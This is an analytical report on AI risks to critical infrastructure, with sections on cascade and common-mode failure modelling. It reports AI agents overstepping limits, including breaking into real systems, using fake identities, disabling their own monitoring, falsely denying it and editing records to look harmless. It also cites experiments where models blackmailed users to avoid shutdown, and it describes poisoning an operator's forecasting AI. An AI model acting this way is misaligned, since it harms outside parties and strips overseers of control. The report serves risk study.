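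AISI's other tests suggest that the improvement is general. In February it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. But these tests use self-contained computer-security tasks and don't measure knowledge of industrial processes.

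The ranges are much easier than a real target. They are small networks with no defenders, the model starts with access, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time, but at a real plant the first failure might alert the staff. A failed attempt at a plant can still cause harm, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands. An AI could interrupt a service while failing to do what its user wanted.

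In September, Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, described tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers of a kind that water utilities use. The largest published study came from Frenos in October. Its researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan how to reach specific objectives. Three models produced complete plans in roughly 90% of attempts, according to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*.

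The other results were far lower. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in only 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the spread hard to interpret, since a model that often refused to help would score badly however skilled it was.

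The study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans. If Frenos divided them equally, each model made 252, which would put the 90% figure within about four points of the true rate. How much a complete plan helps attackers is a larger uncertainty than sampling error. Suppose that a plan works only if the attackers also get into the plant, carry the plan out correctly and get past the safety systems, and that each of those steps has a 20% chance of success. Attackers using a model that plans successfully 90% of the time would then cause the intended damage in 0.7% of attempts, compared with 0.2% for a model that plans successfully 30% of the time. Better planning triples the danger in this example, but most of the difficulty is in the other three steps.

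Frenos also has a commercial interest in the result, and it chose the tasks and the standard for success. But the company used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one would have raised the scores. AISI's May results are probably out of date as well, because OpenAI has since announced that Astra reached the company's critical level of hacking ability. No newer public test appears to cover the most important step, which is causing a specific physical effect at a defended plant with working safety systems.

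### When the target is the operator's own AI

Attackers can also target the AI that helps run a plant. They might feed it false data or hidden instructions, or corrupt the data it learns from. The AI then sends a bad command to equipment that normally accepts its commands.

Suppose an attacker made the forecasting AI at the waterworks predict 20% less demand at the morning peak. The AI would calculate that the tank needed 19,200 litres instead of 24,000. Since the tank already holds 20,000 litres at a level of 2.0 metres, the AI would skip the overnight refill, and the town would run out of water at about 6:33, as it did when the AI omitted the refill by mistake. No valve would move outside its limits, so the safety system would not act. Investigators might well blame the outage on a poor forecast.

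An attacker gains more from an AI that operates valves than from one that only gives advice, because a person can still reject bad advice. Rules about what an agent may do offer little protection unless they are technically enforced, because an attacker who controls the agent can use any password it has, including one it is not supposed to use.

Little public evidence shows how often such attacks happen. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, found that about one in eight reported AI breaches involved agents, according to Breaking Agent's *Agentic AI flagged as major cyber risk in new critical infra report*. The figure covers AI systems of every kind, so it can't be used to estimate how many breaches were in infrastructure. No public case appears to have led to physical damage.

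### Does AI remove the expertise barrier?

Many specialists think that attackers' ignorance used to protect industrial systems and that AI is removing this protection. The US agencies wrote in August that AI-generated code was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools. Mueller told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or study technical manuals. Hultquist expects weaker groups to gain abilities once limited to the most capable states, because an AI agent can learn for them how industrial systems work.

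Others reply that AI mainly helps people exploit weaknesses that owners should have fixed years ago. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly Cyber Threats Report* (2026), the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expects advanced AI to accelerate and amplify existing threats more than create new types of attack. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, blamed the water attacks on 40 or 50 years of neglected maintenance. Even the agents in Taiwan did not need to exploit previously unknown flaws.

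The year's incidents mostly support this reply about gaining access. Pearson wrote to NPR, "Disrupting industrial equipment at scale now depends on exposure, not skill." If that is true, causing a minor disruption already required little expertise, so AI could do little to make it easier in that respect.

The July attackers reached thousands of devices but achieved little, apparently because they didn't understand what the devices controlled. An AI model might provide that understanding, and the AISI and Frenos results suggest that models are acquiring some of it. No known attack has yet combined such easy access with a good understanding of the process, so the claim that AI will make catastrophic attacks easy is a reasonable forecast rather than an established fact.

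AI could make attacks more frequent without making anyone an expert, either by speeding up skilled groups or by enabling more unskilled groups to try. If 20 skilled groups each had a 1% chance per year of causing serious physical damage, there would be one such attack every five years on average. If AI doubled each group's chances, there would be one every two and a half years. If it instead enabled 500 unskilled groups to try, each with a 0.1% chance per year, the total would rise to 0.7 attacks a year, or one about every 17 months. These numbers are invented, and deterrence might keep most of the 500 from trying, but they show why AI could be dangerous even if it only speeds up the use of old weaknesses. Repairing those weaknesses would help because it lowers every group's chances, whether or not the group uses AI.

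## AI agents that act without authority

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computer systems without authorisation, including an Australian government health portal. No public evidence shows an agent reaching the controls of physical equipment in this way, so the danger to infrastructure depends on how likely an agent is to reach those controls and cause damage.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates such incidents by how deceptive the agent was and by how far it "knowingly" went beyond the scope its user intended. An agent that changes a pump schedule it is only allowed to read has acted without authority whether or not it knew of the limit, but it has overreached on METR's scale only if it knew.

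### Three explanations

Suppose an agent at a waterworks is told to report errors in a pump schedule but instead changes the schedule. It might do this for any of three reasons.

| Explanation | What happened at the waterworks | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Overzealous pursuit of the task | The agent had signs that it should leave the schedule alone, but changed it to finish the job | It carries on after a reminder of the limit, but stops if it has a permitted way to finish |
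| Misunderstanding of the setting | The agent took the live schedule for a practice copy | It stops when told that the schedule is live |
| A goal that conflicts with the operator's | The agent was pursuing an end the operator would reject, such as making itself harder to replace | It does things that don't help with the task, and pursues the same end in unrelated tasks |

Investigators can test for the first two causes by changing the information the agent has and running it again. A conflicting goal is harder to rule out because it might affect behaviour only in rare situations. Deception doesn't prove that an agent has a conflicting goal, since an overzealous agent may also lie to finish its task.

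The reason an agent acted without authority matters to a plant's owner, because clearer labels might prevent a misunderstanding but would do little to stop an agent that was working against the owner.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute had been running a hacking exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

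In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no real-world harm, but it described the margin in several cases as narrow.

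AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. These runs fit the explanation that the agents were overzealous, because hard tasks may push agents towards forbidden methods. But agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

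Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the runs were independent, but some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. The 19 actions are therefore closer to a few connected episodes than to 19 independent observations.

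In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, experts drew different lessons from the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to the idea of AI "going rogue", saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought that people were grouping together different failures, and that all of them involved a lack of monitoring.

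### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The count depends partly on what the company chooses to publish. Outside researchers revealed that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents continued after moderators began deleting their pages.

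The best-known case is the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents in OpenAI's internal tests escaped restricted environments, worked together and tampered with OpenAI's own systems, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

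On October 20, OpenAI described two cases closer to what a plant owner would fear. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

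**The Medicare portal.** The clearest example involving a public service is in Australia, where *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the incident from documents that the government tabled in parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. But the agent had created a small test file on the server, so it could write data as well as read it.

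OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10, 83 days after the breach. Its email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The government had disclosed the breach by September 24, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister had criticised OpenAI's response.

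The direct harm was small, but this case matters more for infrastructure than the AISI incident because the agent had an ordinary research task. Mitchell's remark, made in August before the breach became public, doesn't fit this case because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything.

### What Anthropic's experiments suggest about the cause

The most detailed public attempt to distinguish between these explanations concerns four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents to misunderstanding, since the models apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

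Researchers reran the models from partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its original behaviour looks like a genuine but careless misunderstanding.

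Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it got into a security company's live database, while describing its surroundings as simulated. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

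Anthropic calls these faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Mythos 5 seems to have misread its setting, but the mistake conveniently let it keep working, so overzealousness may have caused it. If so, a "live system" label might not be enough to stop such an agent at a waterworks.

Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. This is evidence against the third explanation, but it is not decisive, because the company was investigating its own models, has not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth, and got different answers from the models depending on how it worded its questions. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

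Most of the evidence for conflicting goals comes from simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe agents that covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. In their earlier experiments, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Such behaviour is possible under staged conditions, but these results don't explain the incidents on the live internet.

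### The figures for Mythos 5.2

Newer models break the rules less often in tests. When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards and is available to everyone.

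Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. The model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports these figures and says Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low.

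The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much would carry over to real work, because Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness appeared to influence the model's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour.

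A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would at a real plant, because it thinks somebody is checking its conduct, or it might behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that something about the setting was fake, so suspicion may make a model behave worse in that kind of test.

### From an unauthorised action to a disaster

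For this behaviour to cause an infrastructure catastrophe, four things have to be true:

1. An agent takes unauthorised actions.
2. It has, or gains, access to physical controls.
3. It can use them to produce a dangerous effect.
4. Safety systems and staff fail to stop it.

The incidents above establish the first premise, but not how often it would hold at a utility. AISI's 21% comes from hacking exercises with the filters off. In its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which a model might have had internet access, Anthropic found six runs in which a model broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Neither figure comes from agents checking maintenance requests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents and suggests that most of them happened in real use, but a list of incidents doesn't show how many tasks agents completed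 without trouble.

There is much less evidence for the second premise. The agents known to work for grid operators only analyse and advise. The AI that moves valves at ENEOS Materials is a narrow controller that does not look for new ways to complete a task. The danger will grow if companies give general-purpose agents direct control, as some battery, solar and wind operators are reportedly considering. An agent might also gain control by breaking in. One model completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial network in three of ten attempts, but that network had no defenders. The Medicare agent reached a statistics portal, not a system that controls physical equipment.

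Whether an agent could then do serious damage depends on how much damage counts as serious. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The estimate concerns people who want to cause a blackout and keep it going. An overzealous agent would usually have no reason to do either, so a week-long blackout seems an unlikely side effect of its work. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is far lower, and a single wrong command at a hazardous plant might cause that many if the plant's protections also failed.

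Digital and physical incidents differ most on the fourth premise. AISI's agents had been misbehaving for up to three days before anyone noticed, and OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach. The tank in the earlier examples can fill from its normal level to its safety limit in about 13 minutes. Operators watch a plant much more closely than companies were watching these test runs, and they might notice the rising level without knowing that an agent had caused it. A separate safety valve would close regardless of why the agent had acted.

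Those protections are weaker if the agent can alter the alarms or the safety system, or if the harm comes from stopping a service. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Apparently no one has published a test of an unsanctioned agent against a working plant's safety systems and staff, so almost all the evidence for this premise comes from office computers and software projects.

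### The RAND blackout scenario

In the 2025 blackout scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a US research organisation, AI systems already manage the electricity supply, so gaining access to it is largely not a problem for them. Stix and colleagues estimated that the lengthening blackouts would cost about $2.26 trillion. Power cuts on that scale would also threaten water supplies and hospitals.

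The scenario depends instead on the fourth premise, because engineers would have to fail repeatedly to disconnect the AI or run the grid without it. Blackouts would probably last longest at a utility that could no longer restore power by hand the way Ukrainian crews did in 2015, but there has been no such case to measure. The cost estimate does not measure how likely such a failure is.

### METR's judgement and growing capabilities

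Anthropic told METR that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October, METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The review put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

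The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The company had also become less confident, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents in hacking tests.

METR's judgement covers catastrophic harm in general, but its reasoning applies to infrastructure too. The four premises can be written as a sum:

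disasters per year = unauthorised actions per year × P(access) × P(dangerous effect) × P(nobody stops it)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. As an invented example, suppose that agents at infrastructure companies take 100 unauthorised actions a year, and that the three probabilities are 1%, 10% and 1%. These actions would then cause an average of one disaster every 1,000 years. A more capable agent would probably be better at all three steps, and doubling each probability would multiply the risk by eight, to one disaster every 125 years. Limited capability is therefore a fragile reason for confidence, because moderate improvements at each step multiply together.

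Capabilities are growing quickly. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, released only in September, on tasks with checkable results. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent analysis that found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The October judgement about July's models may therefore not hold for the models companies are installing now.

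Better behaviour could offset this. If unauthorised actions fell as much as they did in Anthropic's sandbox test, from 39% to 3.1%, the rate in the example would drop from one disaster every 125 years to about one every 1,600. If companies then used ten times as many agents, it would rise again to about one every 160 years. However, the model may well have recognised that it was being tested, and there is no public figure for how often the same model exceeds its authority in a utility's ordinary work.

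## How failures spread and how much damage they do

On August 14, 2003, a software fault stopped the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. The company's computers moved the stalled alarm program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Operators did not realise that power lines were sagging into trees and shutting off. As each line shut off, its power shifted to others, and about two hours after the alarms stopped, 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity, according to the joint task force that investigated.

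The lines failed in a cascade, in which one failure causes others. The two servers had a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, model, supplier or flaw. Operators can stop a cascade partway by disconnecting the part that is failing, but disconnecting two servers from each other does not remove a flaw they already share.

### How far a cascade goes

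Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, describe a simple way to model cascades. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, each of those can cause more, and the cascade ends when a round produces none. If λ is the average number of failures that each failure causes directly, one initial failure leads to λ failures in the next round, λ² in the round after that, and so on:

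expected total = 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

The expected total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when λ is 0.9 and 20 when λ is 0.95, so a small change in λ matters far more when λ is already close to 1. Cascades always die out if λ is below 1, but above 1 some keep growing until little of the system is left to fail.

The average can be misleading because most cascades are much smaller and a few are much larger. If the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean (λ) of 0.9, about 41% of initial failures cause no others, while nearly 2% lead to more than 100 failures. A company could therefore see years of minor incidents without learning how bad a rare large one would be.

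*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) measures λ from 14 years of records at a large North American utility. It counts outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, and starts a new round within the cascade whenever more than a minute passes between outages. The 10,942 automatic line outages formed 6,687 cascades, and 84% of these stopped at the first round. Overall, λ was 0.28, which implies about 1.4 outages for each initial one.

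In cascades with a weather-related outage, λ was 0.55, and in the others it was 0.13. Part of that gap may not be real spreading, because a storm can knock out several lines independently within an hour, and the method counts those outages as a cascade. The records also cover mostly ordinary days. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, the last and largest part of the collapse took only about seven minutes because the remaining lines were carrying more and more power, and a single fixed λ doesn't capture that acceleration.

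AI could raise or lower λ. A system that reroutes power within seconds might stop a cascade that is too fast for people, while one that reacts badly to unfamiliar conditions might make it worse. If a badly behaved AI raised λ by 0.1, the expected total at this utility would rise from 1.15 to 1.3 on a calm day and from 2.2 to 2.9 in bad weather. Mistakes may also spread furthest in the unfamiliar conditions where an AI is most likely to make them. No one seems to have published measurements of λ on a working grid from before and after a company installed AI.

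Dependence between systems also raises the total number of failures. Suppose that each failure in a power network or a communications network causes an average of 0.5 further failures in the same network. Studied separately, each network averages two failures per cascade. If each failure also causes an average of 0.3 failures in the other network, it causes 0.8 in all, and the average cascade grows to five failures. Analysts who measured only one network would miss this increase. Qi and colleagues found a similar effect within a simulated grid, which was closer to the critical value of 1 when they counted different types of outage together.

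### Why backups fail together

Suppose a pump has two backups, each of which fails to start one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both backups fail together one time in a million. Engineers rarely assume independence, though, because backups often share a design, maintenance crew or software.

The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which the engineer K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define β as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every copy at once. If each backup fails with probability *p*, then:

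P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* at 0.001 and β at 10%, the shared term is 0.0001 and the independent term is less than 0.000001. Both backups therefore fail together about once in ten thousand times, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third backup would barely help, because the shared term would still be 0.0001.

A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for the logic that makes decisions and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. An older checklist goes up to 30%. These values are mostly expert judgements, and Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the IEC questions are ambiguous and the scores unexplained. Their own list of factors that link failures includes "same software". *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta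 factor model to software in digital control systems.

Identical software can have a β close to 100%. In August 2023, the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, received a flight plan containing two different waypoints with the same name. Its flight-planning software could not process the route and shut down for safety. The backup took over, read the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. Neither computer had a hardware fault. The backup would have helped if a disk or power supply had failed, but it ran the same software and so could not handle the same input.

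### When many operators rely on one AI model

The same arithmetic applies when separate companies use one AI model. Suppose fifty waterworks each have an AI that makes a serious error one day in a thousand, or about 18 errors a year in total. If the errors are independent, two will fall on the same day roughly once every two years, and ten almost never will. If 10% of each AI's errors come from a cause that affects all fifty at once, all fifty waterworks will have a serious error on the same day about once every 27 years.

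The average is still 18 errors a year, so nobody would notice the difference in annual totals. But fifty simultaneous failures are worse than fifty separate ones, because a town that loses its water can normally borrow tankers and engineers from its neighbours, who would need them too if their own water failed at the same time.

The beta-factor model probably exaggerates how closely such failures coincide. A flaw in an AI model does harm only when something triggers it, and fifty waterworks using the same one have different sensors, tanks and customers. They would fail together only if they also shared a trigger, such as a faulty update or a regional heatwave.

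Tests of language models suggest that buying AI from different companies does less to prevent shared failures than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

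Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. On 17 of the problems (5.2%), every model failed. If each model had failed half the problems independently of the others, all 67 would have failed together on fewer than one in 100 billion billion problems. The 5.2% rate was also more than twice what Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail.

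These results don't give a value of β for infrastructure. Some of the 17 problems may simply have been too hard for any current model, and an exam lacks the sensors, operators and safety valves that infrastructure has. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) comes slightly closer to a working system, because its models traded in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies had more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether the same is true outside finance.

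Having several models vote is another possible remedy. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked three models to read the official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, ten times each. On the chemicals with two or more warnings, the best model made no mistakes in 70 attempts, the middle one made 7 in 69, and the worst made 30 in 70. Their majority vote was wrong once in 70. Voting protected against the worst model's mistakes but was not clearly better than relying on the best model.

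The experiment used small or older models and only nine chemicals, so the exact rates matter little, but the weaknesses of voting are more general. If all the models read the same wrong document, they will agree on a wrong answer. The program that counts the votes can also fail, and Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that a 5% failure rate there would eliminate most of the vote's advantage over the middle model.

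A β of 10% may well be too low for copies of a single model. Errors from a local sensor stay local, but every copy shares the model's flaws.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack in time or materials. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are common.

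The water tank in the earlier examples takes about 13 minutes to fill from its normal level to its safety limit. A tank with twice the floor area would take 26 minutes and would be more loosely coupled, since the operator would have twice as long to notice a stuck valve. But Perrow thought that adding safety devices sometimes made accidents more likely, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

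Sharma and Pursiainen apply the idea to AI in infrastructure, where many systems exchange information across companies. They argue that small disruptions in these systems can grow into system-wide outages, and that electricity and computing often spread the disruptions further. AI plausibly increases both of Perrow's properties, because it is harder to predict than a conventional controller and acts faster than people can check.

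The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They attributed much of this record to constant training and to staff who could challenge a decision or stop work. This is good evidence that accidents are less inevitable than Perrow suggested, but it is less reassuring about AI. Those organisations relied on experienced people to stay safe, and some companies want AI because such people are retiring.

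Perrow's theory is also hard to test. It has no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so after any accident somebody can say that the system had too much of both. The theory is useful for asking where a plant has no slack, but it can't predict how often the plant will fail.

### Do connected networks collapse more easily?

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) made a well-known mathematical argument that networks that depend on each other are much more fragile than they look. Their paper, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, published in *Nature* in 2010, models a hypothetical power network and communications network in which every power station needs one particular computer to control it and every computer needs one particular station for electricity.

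The model removes some power stations at random, and the computers that depend on them fail. Any station or computer cut off from the main body of its own network fails too. When a station or computer fails, so does its partner in the other network, which cuts off more of that network, and this repeats until nothing else fails.

A random network with an average of four links per point keeps a connected core until it has lost 75% of its points, but two interdependent networks of this kind collapse after losing about 39%. The collapse is sudden, with about 31% of the points still working just before the threshold and essentially none just beyond it. More generally, a single random network needs an average of more than one link per point to hold together, while an interdependent pair needs about 2.45.

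Electrical engineers object that when a line fails, its power moves to other lines according to physical laws, and the next line to fail may be hundreds of miles away. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared an abstract measure of damage with blackout sizes from a model that included power flows. Across 40 areas of the eastern US grid, the correlation was 0.477, so the abstract measure accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size.

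Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, got the opposite result from Buldyrev's. They simulated the Polish grid, connected it to a communications network, and disabled 5% of its points at random. In two of their three versions, more connections between the networks made the grid more robust, because the control centre could see overloaded lines and reduce the load before they failed. Buldyrev's abstract model includes the harm that a connection can do but leaves out the monitoring and control that it was built to provide.

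In the third version, power equipment stopped as soon as its communications failed, and more connections made the grid weaker, as Buldyrev's model predicts. Korkali's team considered this version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid it. In the same experiments, the grid was much more fragile than a simple model of contagion suggested, so abstract models don't always exaggerate the danger.

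The two sides' views have since become fairly close. In their review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Valdez, Shekhtman, Buldyrev and colleagues (2020) accept that such models are simplified and cannot make precise predictions about a particular system. They also accept that a control network can help only if its failure never disables the equipment it controls. Otherwise, they expect connections to do harm, and they point out that control system failures have often played a crucial role in real blackouts.

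The risk of an AI failure cascading depends largely on what a plant does when the AI stops or has to be switched off. Connecting an AI to a water plant's pumps adds less risk if the pumps can keep running on ordinary controls than if they stop too and disrupt the water supply. None of these models represents the separate problem of an AI that keeps running and sends bad commands.

### The CSIRO framework

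Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have tried to describe how general-purpose AI changes these older risks. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an August review of 226 sources, divide the subject into five parts:

- **Capability emergence:** what AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do.
- **Infiltration pathways:** how somebody could compromise an AI system through its data, its suppliers or staff use of unapproved tools.
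- **Cross-system propagation:** how a failure spreads through shared models, shared data and automated decisions.
- **Control authority:** whether people can still intervene effectively, or only in theory.
- **Response capacity:** whether an organisation has the staff, tools and plans to detect a failure and recover.

In the main example, an electricity company uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. An attacker tampers with one of the assistant's sources. During a stressful period, the assistant recommends an action that is unsafe but looks normal, and a tired operator accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems. Meanwhile, other software reuses the wrong information, which delays the response.

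This combines the two ways of spreading. The strain on neighbouring systems could start a cascade, and the reuse of wrong information is a common-mode problem because it makes several tools wrong for the same reason. The operator could refuse the advice, but has little time and no independent information to check it against.

The example is invented, though, and Thapa and colleagues don't estimate how likely any step is. Only 23 of their 226 sources dealt with how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities. They call the evidence on spread sparse and say their counts reflect what people have published, not how often things happen. Their claim that AI will make cascades faster and harder to see is plausible, but they support it mainly with argument.

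### What past failures cost

Records of ordinary failures are a better guide to damage, because a power outage harms a town in much the same way whatever caused it. The failures below are unusually large or well documented, so they show how bad such events can be but not how often they happen. AI is not known to have caused any of them.

| Sector | Failure | Deaths | People affected | Cost | Recovery time |
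|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | North American blackout, 2003 | About 90 in New York City | 50 million | $4–10 billion in the US | Up to four days in the US |
| Power | Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017 | About 3,000, from all effects of the storm | Over 3 million | About $90 billion, mostly storm damage | About 11 months |
| Power | Texas freeze, 2021 | 246 official; about 700 by another estimate | Over 4.5 million homes and businesses | $80–130 billion, including storm damage | About four days |
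| Power | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Fewer than ten reported | Over 50 million | €1.6–4.5 billion | Less than a day |
| Water | Milwaukee contamination, 1993 | 54–69 | About 400,000 ill | $96 million | About a week |
| Transport | UK air traffic control, 2023 | None | Over 700,000 passengers | £75–100 million | Hours, then days of delays |
| Transport | Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | 346 | All aboard two flights | About $20 billion to Boeing | 20 months until US flights resumed |
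| Health | WannaCry attack on England's health service, 2017 | None identified | About 19,000 cancelled appointments | £92 million | About a week |
| Several | CrowdStrike update, 2024 | None confirmed | 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for large US companies | Hours to about ten days |
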